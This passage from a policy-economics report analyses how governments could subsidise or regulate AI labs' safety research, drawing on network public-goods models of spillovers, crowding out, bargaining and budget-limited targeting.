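Nobody has measured k, but *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on common safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found high correlations for many of the benchmarks. A lab could raise its score on such a benchmark by building a more capable model, and a subsidy tied to that score would pay it to do so. These correlations show that a benchmark may fail to pick out safety progress, but they are little help in estimating k because they don't measure how far a particular paper speeds up a rival. *Misalignment or misuse?* proposes that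 technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method could help irresponsible or malicious people. Such assessments would at least help a government sort research into kinds with higher and lower k.

A separate rate for each kind of research would be better than one rate for all of A's work, because a single rate gives A no reason to choose the project that leaks less. If the government paid more for work with a low k, A would have a reason to reduce the leak as well as to do the right amount of work.

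Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives a more pessimistic account of the leak. In this theoretical model, a broker arranges deals in which labs share computing power, data or designs. Each deal brings the labs closer to releasing a dangerous system, so the broker charges a fee equal to the expected extra damage and spends the money on alignment research. But a share ρ of that research actually advances capability. The fund can make the systems safe before the leading lab reaches the point of release only if

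ρ < a / (a + b)

Here a is how much safety the funding buys, which is larger when the dangerous point is further away, and b is how much the leak speeds up capability, which is larger when more safety work remains to be done. If a and b are equal, the fund fails whenever half or more of its research leaks. Above the critical share, extra money doesn't help, and the only remedy is to fund research that leaks less. In a stricter version of the calculation, a very large fund fails at any leak above zero, because capability speeds up faster than safety accumulates.

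The three-lab example has no such point of no return, since each unit of leaked knowledge has a fixed price k. In Kapelko's model, leaked knowledge also shortens the time in which safety work can do any good. If AI development works this way, a government should screen the research it funds before deciding how much to spend. Kapelko suggests screening with a version of the Safetywashing measure, so that the fund would support only projects whose results correlate weakly enough with general capability. But some valuable safety research may always correlate with capability to some extent, as Kapelko accepts, and a strict limit would exclude it.

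### How far the formula generalises

The three-lab example uses convenient numbers, so its main lesson might not hold in larger networks or with other cost functions. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, prove a general version of that lesson for networks in which links can differ in strength and run one way. People in their model choose how much effort to put into a public good. Each person's benefit depends on their own effort plus a weighted sum of others' effort, and each further unit adds less benefit than the last. Effort has a constant cost per unit.

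Naghizadeh and Liu distinguish a person's dependencies, the effects they receive from others, from their influences, the effects they have on others. When everyone does some work, dependencies affect both the Nash equilibrium and the efficient outcome, while influences affect only the efficient outcome. A person acting alone ignores their influences, so the corrective subsidy in the lab model has to account for column i, which contains lab i's influences on other labs.

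One example has a hub linked to three other labs. Effort costs every lab 0.37 per unit, and each link has a strength of 0.2 in both directions. In the efficient outcome, the hub behaves as if its effort cost only 0.17, and the others as if theirs cost 0.33. If the others can use more of the hub's work, at a strength of 0.3, these figures become 0.04 for the hub and 0.36 for the others, so the hub should do more and the others less.

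Naghizadeh and Liu leave targeted taxes and subsidies to future work, but the right rates follow from these figures. Lowering the hub's actual cost to its efficient perceived cost takes a subsidy of about 0.20 per unit at first and about 0.32 after the links become stronger. The other labs' subsidies fall from about 0.03 to 0.01 because the hub now needs their work less, though they still send it the same share. So the rule that a link's value depends on the recipient's need also holds without the squared losses of the three-lab example.

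### What labs might agree among themselves

If labs could bargain, B and C might pay A to do more. With h = 0, another unit of A's work at the planner's outcome is worth 0.5 × 3.33 = 1.67 to each of them. If each paid that price, A would receive 3.33 per unit, which equals the corrective subsidy. Economists call such individual prices for a shared good Lindahl prices, after Erik Lindahl.

This deal would leave out the public's interest. With h = 1, the planner's outcome leaves B and C with shortfalls of 2, so another unit of A's work is worth only 1 to each. Together they would pay 2 of the 6 that A should receive as a subsidy, and the government would have to add the other 4.

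In *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, Elliott and Golub (2021) study agreements in which participants compensate each other with effort instead of money. They start with how much of their own effort each participant would give for one more unit of someone else's. A table of these exchange rates, called the benefits matrix, shows whether a better deal is still possible.

Suppose two labs can each use half of the other's work, with T = 10 and h = 0. Acting alone, each does 4 units. If they have agreed on 4.3 each, a further unit from the rival would be worth 1.78 to a lab, while a further unit of its own would leave it 0.75 worse off. Each lab would therefore do up to 2.4 more units in return for one more from its rival, so both gain if both do a little more. At 4.62 units each, a lab would do at most one more unit in return for one from its rival, and no further trade can help them both.

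Elliott and Golub prove that this condition holds generally. If everyone contributes something, an outcome is efficient exactly when the largest eigenvalue of the benefits matrix is 1. This eigenvalue measures how much a favour grows or shrinks, on average, as people pass it around the network. If it is above 1, someone can do more, those who benefit can pass on part of the gain by doing more themselves, and everyone ends up better off.

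At Lindahl prices, contributions are efficient, and each participant's effort equals the sum of the others' efforts, weighted by how much the participant values each one at the margin. Effort is therefore an eigenvector centrality, meaning that a participant contributes a lot if it benefits from others who also contribute a lot.

This is compatible with the subsidy formula, which gives a lab nothing for the spillovers it receives. Under Elliott and Golub's agreement, a lab that benefits from others' work has to contribute work of its own in return, whereas under a government subsidy taxpayers cover the cost and the lab owes nothing. Both arrangements can be efficient, but a lab that learns a lot from its rivals would do better under the subsidy.

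Elliott and Golub's theorem does not cover the three-lab example, because they assume that every group gets some benefit from the work of those outside it. A gets nothing from B or C, so B and C cannot offer research in exchange for A's. They would have to pay A, or the government would have to intervene. Elliott and Golub show more generally that voluntary agreements have less scope when those best able to help others rarely benefit from others' efforts. A lab that publishes leading safety research and learns little in return is in that position.

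Their work also shows that a lab's importance to a bargain can be very different from the size of its correct subsidy. In one example with four participants, the one that gives the smallest benefits is the only one whose absence would rule out every worthwhile deal. All the loops in the network run through it, and without a loop no participant gets anything back for the benefits it gives. A lab in that position would receive only a small spillover subsidy, but it would be the worst one to leave out of negotiations.

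Efficient prices may leave someone worse off. *When Do Markets Work?* (2026) gives an example in which a consumer who does substantial harm to others is worse off when the market moves to Lindahl prices. The same happens to A in the leak case. With h = 1 and k = 15, A pays a tax of 3 on each of 3.5 units, and its loss including the tax is 37.8, compared with 25 without policy. A would therefore have reason to oppose the tax, even though total loss falls.

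### When effects pass from one firm to the next

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, come closest to a formula of this kind for AI. They study how much firms that deploy AI agents (systems that take actions such as making payments) will each spend on preventing a cyberattack. An attacker who compromises one firm can move on to the firms connected to it, and from those to others.

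A firm in this model protects itself, including from attacks that would spread from it to others and then return, but it ignores the harm to everyone else. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the firm's underinvestment is proportional to its Katz centrality, minus the part that counts paths back to the firm itself. Katz centrality counts every path leading out of a firm and gives longer paths less weight. In a one-way chain of three firms where each step has a weight of 0.5, the first firm's adjusted centrality is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, the middle firm's is 0.5 and the last firm's is zero.

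In a simulated network of 200 firms, each linked to six others on average, the average reach was 2.47, of which direct links accounted for 0.72. A regulator who counted only each firm's immediate neighbours would therefore miss more than two thirds of the effect. Requiring every firm to meet the planner's level of prevention lowered expected harm by 39.1%, but the parameters are illustrative, so this figure is not a forecast. The model also concerns users of AI agents, whose needs differ from those of the labs that develop them.

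Nagaraj and Lee recommend a minimum level of prevention for each firm, set according to its centrality. In their model, a subsidy proportional to centrality would produce the same choices. Each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, because one more unit of prevention always lowers its own risk by the same amount, so talks between the firms would not help unless they led to binding commitments. Unlike these firms, the AI labs in the three-lab example do respond to each other.

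The lab formula contains only direct links because G already records the share of a lab's own work that reaches each of the others, whether directly or through other labs. If B builds half of A's method into a tool and C can use half of that tool, g_CA should be 0.25 even if nobody at C has read A's paper. A government that estimated G only from direct contacts, such as joint papers or staff moves, would miss these indirect routes and pay too little to the labs whose work spreads furthest through them.

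## What happens when one lab's safety work lets others do less?

The corrective subsidies in the three-lab example already account for crowding out, where B and C cut their safety work because A does more. But crowding out can still mislead a government that judges its policy by how much safety work the industry does, or that can subsidise only some of the labs.

### Following one unit of subsidy

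Suppose the government raises A's subsidy by 1 per unit of work. A then does 0.5 more units. B can use half of them, or 0.25, so it cuts its own work by 0.125 and still ends up 0.125 safer. C does the same.

| | Change in own work | Change in usable safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| B | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| C | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| Total | +0.25 | +0.75 |

The cuts by B and C cancel half of A's increase, yet all three labs are safer. If five labs could each use half of A's work, their cuts would add up to 0.625 and total safety work would fall by 0.125, but every lab would still be safer. With h = 0, A's corrective subsidy in that case is 7.14. The subsidy lowers total work from 23.8 to 22.9 units and total loss from 95.3 to 78.6. A government that judged the subsidy against a target for total safety investment would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

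Bervoets and Makihara, in *Public Goods in Networks*, give a general way to predict whether helping one participant raises or lowers total contributions. Applied to the lab model, their method gives each lab a score y_i, the change in total work when its subsidy rises by 1:

y_i = ½ (1 − Σ_k g_ki y_k)

A lab whose work nobody else can use scores 0.5. Lab A scores 0.25 if two other labs can use its work, zero if four can, and −0.125 if five can. Bervoets and Makihara call a participant with a score of zero a neutral player, because helping it changes what individuals do but not the total. As in the subsidy formula, the sum runs down column i of G, but here each useful link lowers the lab's score. The labs that deserve the highest subsidies may therefore be the ones whose subsidies add least to total safety work.

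B splits the help evenly only because its costs rise as steeply as its shortfall losses. If B's work cost ½ c x_B², B would cut its own work by 1/(1 + c) of the help it received. When c is small, each extra unit of work costs barely more than the last, so B would cut back by almost the full amount. Naghizadeh and Liu assume a constant cost per unit, so in their model help from others saves an active participant money but leaves it no better supplied. Crowding out should be mildest where extra work quickly gets more expensive, for instance because experienced safety researchers are scarce.

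The public gets none of the money B saves by cutting back. This doesn't matter if B faces its own correct subsidy, since a small cut then saves B as much as everyone together loses from it. But if h = 1 and the government can subsidise only A, the formula sets A's subsidy at 7.1 instead of the best rate of 6.3, because it counts all of A's help to B and C as extra safety. In this example, the mistake raises total loss only slightly, from 63.0 to 63.3, compared with 60 when all three labs receive their correct subsidies.

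### Effects further along the chain

A subsidy also affects labs that cannot use any of the subsidised work. Suppose B can use half of A's work and C can use half of B's, but C can use none of A's. One more unit of subsidy for A raises A's work by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.125. C then gets less from B and does 0.031 more work itself, but this replaces only half of what it lost, so the subsidy to A leaves C slightly less safe.

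If half of what B learns from A also reaches C, g_CA is 0.25 and the subsidy makes C 0.031 safer instead of less safe. A government that overlooked this indirect route would wrongly expect the subsidy to harm C.

Naghizadeh and Liu show that effects alternate in this way along paths of any length. In the lab model, as long as the links are not too strong, the labs' work is

x = ½ (I − ½G + ¼G² − …)(T + s)

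Here x lists each lab's safety work, and T + s lists each lab's need plus its subsidy. The I term covers a lab's own need and subsidy, the G term covers direct links between labs, and the G² term covers two-step paths. Each further step halves the weight and flips the sign.

In one of Naghizadeh and Liu's examples, participant P can use some of Q's and R's effort, and Q can use some of P's. When the share of R's effort that P can use rises from 0.2 to 0.4, P's effort falls from 0.63 to 0.42. Q's effort rises from 0.88 to 0.92, which makes up for part of the drop. R's effort stays at 1 because R uses nobody else's.

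Most networks connect two labs by several paths of different lengths, so one lab's total effect on the other can be positive or negative. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, identify an exception when links are two-way, participants fall into two groups, and every link runs between the groups. Helping one participant then raises effort elsewhere in its own group and lowers it in the other. They also show that a participant who does nothing can stop a chain of reactions, because it still does nothing after a small change in the help it receives. Similarly, a lab without a safety team has no safety work to cut when a rival publishes more.

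### When a few labs do all the work

One lab's safety work can lead others to stop theirs altogether. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) found that every social network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and others free-ride, and that many networks have no other kind. The model assumes that effort has a constant cost per unit and that people benefit fully from their neighbours' effort.

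Suppose, under those assumptions, that B and C can use all of A's work, A can use all of theirs, and each lab wants 1 unit. In one equilibrium, A does 1 unit and the others do nothing. In another, B and C do 1 unit each and A does nothing. The first is cheaper but fragile. If A slips to 0.9, B and C each do 0.1. A can now use 0.2 from them and cuts back to 0.8, so they go up to 0.2 each. This continues until B and C do everything. The second equilibrium survives a similar slip by B or C, because A still receives more than it needs and does not react.

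One-way links can remove this instability. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, prove that the participants who do all the work in such an equilibrium must form a kernel, a group in which no member can use another member's work and everyone outside can use the work of at least one member. If B and C can use A's work but A cannot use theirs, the only kernel is A alone. A has no reason to cut back when B and C do more, so its work recovers after a drop.

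Any network without loops has exactly one kernel, but a network with a loop may have none. Suppose B uses A's work, C uses B's and A uses C's. If A works, B stops, so C has to work, which gives A a reason to stop. In the only equilibrium, each lab does half a unit of work.

Huang and colleagues also prove that making one-way links two-way leaves every specialised equilibrium in place, and conclude that the change improves welfare. But an equilibrium can survive the change and become unstable. In the example with A, B and C, two-way links also allow an outcome that takes 2 units of work where 1 was enough. Bramoullé and Kranton likewise warned in 2007 that a new link can lower welfare, because it gives people access to more of the public good but weakens their reasons to contribute.

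If there are several equilibria, a government cannot predict what a subsidy will do from the links alone. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that there is always exactly one equilibrium if and only if I + G is a P-matrix. This means that its determinant is positive, and stays positive when any set of labs is removed from both the rows and the columns. For two labs, the condition is

g_12 × g_21 < 1

In the example, when both links are 0.5, each participant does two thirds of a unit of effort. When both are 2, meaning a neighbour's effort is worth twice one's own, there are three equilibria. In two of them, one participant does everything and the other does nothing. In the third, each does a third of a unit.

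For two-way links of equal strength, Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2011), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, find that the answer depends on the network's lowest eigenvalue. This negative number is largest in size when the network has two sides with many links between them and few within them, because each side's reaction then sets off another on the opposite side. Bramoullé and Kranton's 2015 survey compares two networks of six people in which each person has three links. If all the links run between two groups of three, there is only one equilibrium as long as each person responds to a neighbour's change by less than a third of that change. In the other network, where some neighbours are also linked to each other, the outcome with everyone active stays stable up to a response of one half.

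The labs in the running model react only half as strongly as participants with constant costs, so multiple equilibria are harder to produce. With two groups of three labs, multiple equilibria are possible only if each lab can use more than two thirds of the work of every lab in the other group and none of the work of the other labs in its own. At a share of 0.7, three labs could do 5 units each while the other three received 10.5 units and did none themselves. The model always has a single equilibrium when every lab can use the same share of every other lab's work. Published research probably brings the industry closer to that case, because any lab can read it.

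Labs can also be limited in how much safety work they can do. *Constrained public goods in networks* (Allouch and King, 2019) adds such a limit to Bramoullé and Kranton's model. If A could do at most 0.6 units and B and C each needed 1, neither could free-ride entirely on A.

A government that tries to increase safety work by helping labs that do none can lower the total instead. In Bervoets and Makihara's model, where participants are identical and links run both ways, helping active participants raises total contributions, while helping inactive participants who have more than enough support to remain so lowers them. A lower total need not mean less safety, as in the example with five recipients.

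### Moving money between labs

The subsidies so far have paid for each unit of safety work. A fixed grant would not change how much safety work a lab does in the running model, because the lab's best choice does not depend on how much money it has. But some real labs may have tight safety budgets that would grow with a grant.

Allouch and King (2021), in *Welfare targeting in networks*, study this kind of response in a model where people divide their income between private spending and a public good that their neighbours can also use. They prove that a small tax or grant affects people's welfare only through the neighbourhood total, the net amount that a person and their neighbours receive. For five people in a line, the government could take 1 each from the first and fourth and give 1 each to the second and fifth. Every neighbourhood total would be zero, so nobody would be better or worse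 off.

Some schemes that have no effect on welfare leave the government with money to spare. Suppose two linked people form a core, and each has two neighbours of their own on the edge. The government takes 1 from each of the four people on the edge and gives 1 to each of the two in the core. The transfers again sum to zero in every neighbourhood, but the government has 2 left, which it can share out to make everyone better off.

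A transfer can also hurt the people who receive it. If the neighbours who pay for it then contribute less to the public good, the recipients may lose more from that than they gain in income. Allouch and King show that in some networks all the payers gain and all the recipients lose.

The previous section suggested funding A's subsidy with a fixed levy on B and C. If B and C paid part of the levy out of their safety budgets, they would do less safety work than the running model predicts. Allouch and King's results don't give the size of this reduction, because they assume two-way links of equal strength and cover only people who contribute. But they show why a government should consider how a tax or subsidy affects labs other than the one that pays or receives it.

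### A safety rule that reduces safety

A legal minimum can cause crowding out even between companies that would otherwise not react to each other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. The model maker first brings the technology to some level of safety, which the application company can then raise. Each company pays for the safety it adds, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product.

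In their simplest case, the final product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. A regulator then requires the application company to reach at least 0.49, which looks harmless. If the companies always split the revenue equally, the model gives these results:

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the application company |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker's contribution | 0.25 | 0 |
| Application company's contribution | 0.25 | 0.49 |
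| Safety of the final product | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Model maker's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Application company's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 |

Without the rule, the application company adds 0.25 whatever the model maker does, so the product would be less safe and earn less if the model maker contributed nothing. With the rule, the application company has to fill the gap, so the model maker can stop paying for safety and lose very little revenue. The model maker cuts its contribution by 0.25, and the application company adds only 0.24.

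Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some minimum below the unregulated safety level makes the product less safe. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and a minimum of 0.38 would make the product 24% less safe. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect. A minimum of 0.5 or above cannot make the product less safe, but it can still shift the burden to the application company. With a minimum of 0.6, the model maker contributes only 0.05, just enough to keep the application company from leaving the market.

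Regulating both companies fixes this. If the model maker has to reach 0.5 and the application company has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without the rule, both would have liked such a deal, but each would have gained by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of the game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and minimums just below the unregulated level again backfired when they fell mainly on the application company.

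A per-unit subsidy avoids the problem because it does not guarantee a final level of safety. In the equal-split case, paying the application company 0.1 per unit would raise its contribution from 0.25 to 0.3. The model maker would still contribute 0.25, because nobody would make up the difference if it did less.

In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares regulating only application companies to requiring restaurants to inspect every ingredient while leaving their suppliers unregulated. The article raises this question about the European Union's AI Act, which sets different requirements for companies that provide general-purpose models and companies that build on them. Laufer stresses that the economic model does not measure the effects of any existing law.

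The result also depends on customers paying more for safer products. If customers did not notice a danger, the model maker in this game would do nothing about it even without a rule, so a weak rule could not lead it to do less. Weak rules are therefore more likely to backfire for everyday errors, such as invented facts in a medical summary, than for rare catastrophes.

### Do labs really cut back?

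The running model assumes that labs' safety efforts are strategic substitutes. This is plausible for a test or filter that another lab can adopt unchanged. A lab that expects such a tool soon may also wait for it. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, people deciding whether to experiment consider what they will later learn from others in their network.

Competition for a good reputation could instead push labs to do more safety work. If one lab publishes thorough safety tests, customers and recruits may expect the same from its rivals. Naghizadeh and Liu describe a similar pattern in innovation, where a company may have to experiment more because its competitors do.

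Security efforts can also be complements, because if attackers choose the weakest target, each company has to keep up with the others' defences. A criminal looking for help from a chatbot may likewise try the one with the weakest safeguards. In that case, a lab's better safeguards shift some of the danger to its rivals, which is a negative externality. The subsidy formula would have to subtract this harm.

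Labs may also need their own expertise to use what others discover. Balzer and Benlahlou (2026), in *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks*, give the example of recombinant DNA, a method of combining genetic material from different sources. It spread slowly at first because scientists could learn it only by working with people who already knew it. Similarly, a lab with no interpretability researchers might gain little from a rival's paper on how a model represents deception.

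But the need for expertise does not by itself make efforts complements. Suppose A's results help B only by making each unit of B's own work 50% more productive. With the costs in the running example, B would do 5 units of work without A's results and 4.6 with them, because the smaller amount of work would still bring it closer to the safety it needs. If B's work cost four times as much, B would do 2 units without A's results and 2.4 with them, because it would be far enough from the safety it needs for the higher productivity to make extra work worthwhile. The same discovery could therefore lead a lab close to its safety goal to cut back and one far from it to do more.

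The effect of a subsidy depends heavily on whether other labs mostly respond by doing more safety work or less. If B and C responded to A's extra 0.5 units by each doing 0.125 more instead of 0.125 less, total work would rise by 0.75 instead of 0.25. Naghizadeh and Liu show that when efforts are very strong complements, participants can keep raising their effort in response to each other without reaching an equilibrium, unless something caps it.

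Evidence from cancer research points towards complements. Balzer and Benlahlou used all cancer-related publications and patents to map who had written papers or made inventions together. Researchers and inventors who were more central in these networks were more productive, as the paper's model of complements predicts. A person's scientific productivity also raised their productivity as an inventor, but Balzer and Benlahlou detected no effect in the other direction.

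People choose their collaborators, so a productive group may consist of people who would have done well anyway. To reduce this problem, Balzer and Benlahlou used characteristics such as a shared institution to predict who would work together, then used the predicted links to estimate the effect of the real ones. They also allowed for differences between communities of researchers.

Even a convincing result for cancer research would not settle how AI labs respond to each other's safety work. Collaborators choose to help each other, while a lab can read a rival's paper without the rival's consent. The study measures how much people produce, not how much their employers decide to spend. Researchers generally benefit from another publication however many they have, whereas a lab may stop spending on safety once it considers its product safe enough. The findings are more relevant to joint projects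 between labs, or to researchers who move between labs, than to published tools that a rival can adopt.

### Testing it on AI labs

A standard way to measure such reactions, described in Bramoullé and Kranton's survey, is to estimate

x_i = x_i⁰ + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j + ε_i

where x_i⁰ is the work lab i would do on its own, given what researchers can observe about it, and ε_i covers everything they cannot observe. A negative δ means that labs' efforts are substitutes, and a positive one that they are complements.

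Researchers can't estimate δ just by checking whether labs' safety budgets rise and fall together, because labs react to one another at the same time and also react to the same news. If a serious incident made every lab hire more safety researchers, their efforts would look like complements even if each lab would have cut back in response to its rivals' hiring alone. Researchers would need an event that changed one lab's safety work for reasons unrelated to the other labs, such as a grant or the unexpected departure of a research team. In other fields, economists often use the characteristics of a person's indirect contacts to isolate such changes, but this works poorly when almost every lab can read every other lab's research.

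The data would also have to cover labs that do no safety work. Bramoullé and Kranton warn that estimates can be biased if they ignore that people cannot contribute less than zero. This matters here because four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's count had published no papers on extreme risks.

With so few leading labs, it would help to compare research topics as well as companies. For example, researchers could check whether, after one lab releases a test for dangerous chemistry knowledge, its rivals do less work on chemistry than on topics where nothing new has appeared. They could look at published work first, but a fall in publications might only mean that the rivals had become more secretive, so they would also need confidential figures on staff and computing power by topic. A government that already funds safety research could produce better evidence by choosing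 at random which of several suitable topics to fund first, then comparing how much work other labs do on each.

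## Which labs should a limited budget go to?

With h = 1, the corrective subsidies in the three-lab example would cost the government 64. It would pay A 6 per unit for 8 units of work, and B and C 2 per unit for 4 units each. A government with less money has to choose between labs. Starting from no policy, the first unit of money spent on A lowers total loss by about 1.06, compared with 0.50 for B or C.

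These figures come from a simple formula:

gain per unit of money = v_i × r_i / x_i

Here v_i is how much one more unit of lab i's work lowers total loss once the other labs have reacted, and r_i is how many extra units the lab does when its subsidy rises by 1. The formula divides by x_i, the lab's existing work, because the government also pays for work the lab would have done anyway. This gives 10.6 × 0.5 / 5, or about 1.06, for A and 3.75 × 0.5 / 3.75, or 0.50, for B.

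The corrective subsidy assumes an unlimited budget, so its formula includes neither r_i nor the total cost. With a limited budget, a lab that barely responds to a subsidy, or already does a lot of safety work, is a worse target than its value to others would suggest.

A's advantage shrinks as its subsidy rises. The government should spend on A alone until A's subsidy reaches about 2.1, which costs 12.7. Other ways of spending the same amount achieve less:

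| How the government spends 12.7 | Subsidy for A | Subsidy for B and C (each) | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A only | 2.1 | 0 | 9.3 |
| Same rate for all | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| On B and C only | 0 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

Spending 12.7 on lab A achieves 47% of the possible gain at a fifth of the cost of the full corrective subsidies. With more money, the government should raise all three subsidies together, so that the last unit of money produces the same gain at every lab.

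If collecting one unit of tax costs the economy an extra 0.3, the government should stop increasing subsidies when another unit of spending brings a gain of only 0.3. A's subsidy would then be 3.3 instead of 6, and B and C would each get 0.6 instead of 2.

The best targets also depend on how the government pays. If it pays only for work beyond what each lab would do without policy, low subsidy rates cost little because they buy little extra work, and doubling every rate quadruples the bill. Even a small budget should then subsidise B and C as well as A, with A's rate about 2.3 times theirs.

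### Splitting a policy into components

Galeotti and colleagues also assume that costs rise with the square of the policy, and their theorem shows how to choose targets in networks of any size. In their model, each participant chooses an amount x_i according to

x_i = b_i + β Σ_j g_ij x_j

where b_i is the participant's own return from doing more, before counting any effect of the others. A positive β makes the amounts strategic complements, and a negative β makes them substitutes. The running model has this form, with β = −½ and b_i = ½(T + s_i).

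Before the participants choose, a planner can change their returns from the initial values b_i⁰ to new values b_i. The planner wants the highest total welfare, subject to a budget C:

Σ_i (b_i − b_i⁰)² ≤ C

The main theorem assumes that links are equally strong in both directions and that reactions are weak enough to produce a single equilibrium. It also assumes that total welfare equals w Σ x_i², where w is a constant.

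A push to one participant sets off reactions throughout the network, which makes it hard to compare targets one at a time. Galeotti and colleagues instead look for patterns of pushes that keep their shape as the reactions spread. These patterns are the eigenvectors of G, or its principal components. If the planner pushes along a component with eigenvalue λ, the participants' amounts change in the same pattern, multiplied by an amplification factor:

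1 / (1 − βλ)

Suppose two labs in the running model can each use half of the other's work. The component that pushes both labs in the same direction has λ = 0.5, and the one that pushes them in opposite directions has λ = −0.5. If both returns rise by 1, each lab does only 0.8 more units, because each cuts back in response to the other. If one return rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the first lab does 1.33 more units and the second does 1.33 fewer, because each lab's reaction amplifies the other's change.

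Any policy is a mixture of components. For example, raising only the first lab's return by 1 is the same as raising both labs' returns by 0.5, then raising the first's by another 0.5 and lowering the second's by 0.5. The first change increases each lab's work by 0.4. The second increases the first lab's work by 0.67 and reduces the second lab's by the same amount. In total, the first lab's work rises by 1.07 and the second lab's falls by 0.27.

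The theorem gives the best size for each part of the mixture. Relative to how much of a component the initial returns already contain, the planner should change it by

wα / (μ − wα), where α = 1 / (1 − βλ)²

and μ is the welfare that the last unit of budget adds. In the two-lab network, α is 0.64 for the shared push and 1.78 for the opposite push. With a very small budget, μ is so large that the relative changes are roughly proportional to α, and the opposite push gets 2.8 times as much. If w = ½ and a larger budget has brought μ down to 1, it gets 17 times as much. As the budget grows further, μ approaches the largest value of wα, and almost the whole policy follows that one component.

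Under complements, the first component has the highest amplification. Its entries are the participants' eigenvector centralities, which all have the same sign, so the planner encourages everyone and gives the most encouragement to the most central participants. Under substitutes, the last component has the highest amplification. It divides the network into two sets with most links running between them, and the planner encourages one set and discourages the other. Most neighbours then move in opposite directions, which limits crowding out.

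Galeotti and colleagues illustrate both cases in a network of 11 participants, in which an intermediate node connects two hubs. The participants play an investment game in which each receives

x_i (b_i + β Σ_j g_ij x_j) − ½ x_i²

With a budget about 125 times the sum of the squared initial returns, the best policy is close to the first component when β = 0.1 and close to the last when β = −0.1. Both cases use the same network, so changing the sign of β is enough to turn a policy that encourages everyone into one that discourages part of the network.

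The budget needed for one component to dominate depends on the gap between eigenvalues, which under substitutes means the gap between the lowest two. Galeotti and colleagues compare a network where these are −3 and −1.64 with one where they are −2.62 and −2.30. In the first, every link runs between two sets and no other division works nearly as well, so the best policy is close to the last component even with a fairly small budget. In the second, two different divisions are almost equally good, so the initial returns affect the choice until the budget is much larger. With β = −0.1 and the same initial returns, the budget that their theorem requires would be more than 20 times as large in the second network.

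This is a problem when the method is applied to published research. If every lab could use the same share of every other lab's work, all the eigenvalues except the first would be equal, with no gap between them. Every policy that encouraged some labs and discouraged others by the same total amount would then be amplified equally, so the government would have no reason based on the network to prefer one group of labs over another.

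The best policy also depends on the planner's aim. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020) point out in *Supplement to “Targeting Interventions in Networks”* that the average squared amount equals the variance plus the square of the average amount. A planner who maximises the average squared amount therefore values differences between participants as well as a high average. If the planner wanted only the highest total amount, and everyone's links added up to the same strength, the best policy would push everyone equally, even when the amounts are substitutes.

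The planner's best choice also depends on the quadratic cost in the investment game. If the cost rose only in proportion to the size of each push, the planner would spend the whole budget on one participant, much as the government in the three-lab example should start with A alone if it has to pay for every unit of work.

The planner needs to know the network, but it doesn't need to know every participant's initial return. If it knows only the expected returns, and can add the same amount to a participant's return whatever the true values are, it should act as if the expected returns were certain.

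### When links run one way

The supplement extends the method to one-way links, such as those in the three-lab example, by using the singular value decomposition of the matrix M = I − βG. The decomposition pairs each pattern of pushes with a pattern of responses and gives each pair a singular value σ. A push of length 1 along a pattern produces a response of length 1/σ along the pattern paired with it.

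The three-lab network has these pairs:

| Push on A, B and C | Response of A, B and C | Singular value | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77, −0.45, −0.45 | 0.64, −0.54, −0.54 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.64, 0.54, 0.54 | 0.77, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.19 | 0.84 |

With two-way links, pushes and responses have the same pattern, but here they differ. Under the most amplified push, A's return rises by 0.77 and A does 0.77 more units, since no other lab affects it. B's return falls by 0.45, but B does 0.65 fewer units because it also cuts back in response to A's extra work. Dividing these changes in work by 1.19 gives the response pattern in the table. A government that looked only at the changes in work would overestimate how hard it had pushed B and C.

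In their published supplement, Galeotti and colleagues order the singular values from largest to smallest, then write that large interventions follow the first principal component of M. This is confusing because amplification is 1/σ, so it is greatest for the smallest singular value, which comes last in their order.

### Why the theorem does not justify taxing A's neighbours

If the government used the first row of the table as a rule for safety subsidies, it would subsidise A's safety work and tax B's and C's. The corrective subsidies never tax B or C, which get zero when h = 0 and 2 each when h = 1.

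One reason for the difference is that the planner in Galeotti and colleagues' model changes what participants gain from their work, whereas a subsidy only transfers money. Suppose a single participant in the investment game has a return of 5 per unit. It does 5 units and gains 12.5. If a better tool raises its return to 6, it does 6 units and gains 18. If the government instead pays it a subsidy of 1 per unit, it also does 6 units but gains only 12, excluding the subsidy, because its return on each unit is still 5 and the sixth unit costs more than that.

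Better tools therefore bring increasing gains in this game, while a subsidy gains nothing unless it corrects some external effect. These increasing gains make it worthwhile to concentrate a large budget on one component.

The supplement does include a version with money. In it, each participant is a large group of people who choose whether to take an action, and the planner pays those who are close to changing their minds. The total payment rises with the square of the change, as the theorem requires. But Galeotti and colleagues keep the same measure of welfare, which treats the people who accept payment as if they gained from the action itself. The payment only just makes up for what those people lose by taking the action, so this version does not make the theorem a rule for ordinary subsidies.

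The investment game with a negative β also has a negative externality, so the planner protects the participants it encourages by discouraging their neighbours. But B's and C's safety work doesn't harm A, and it protects the public.

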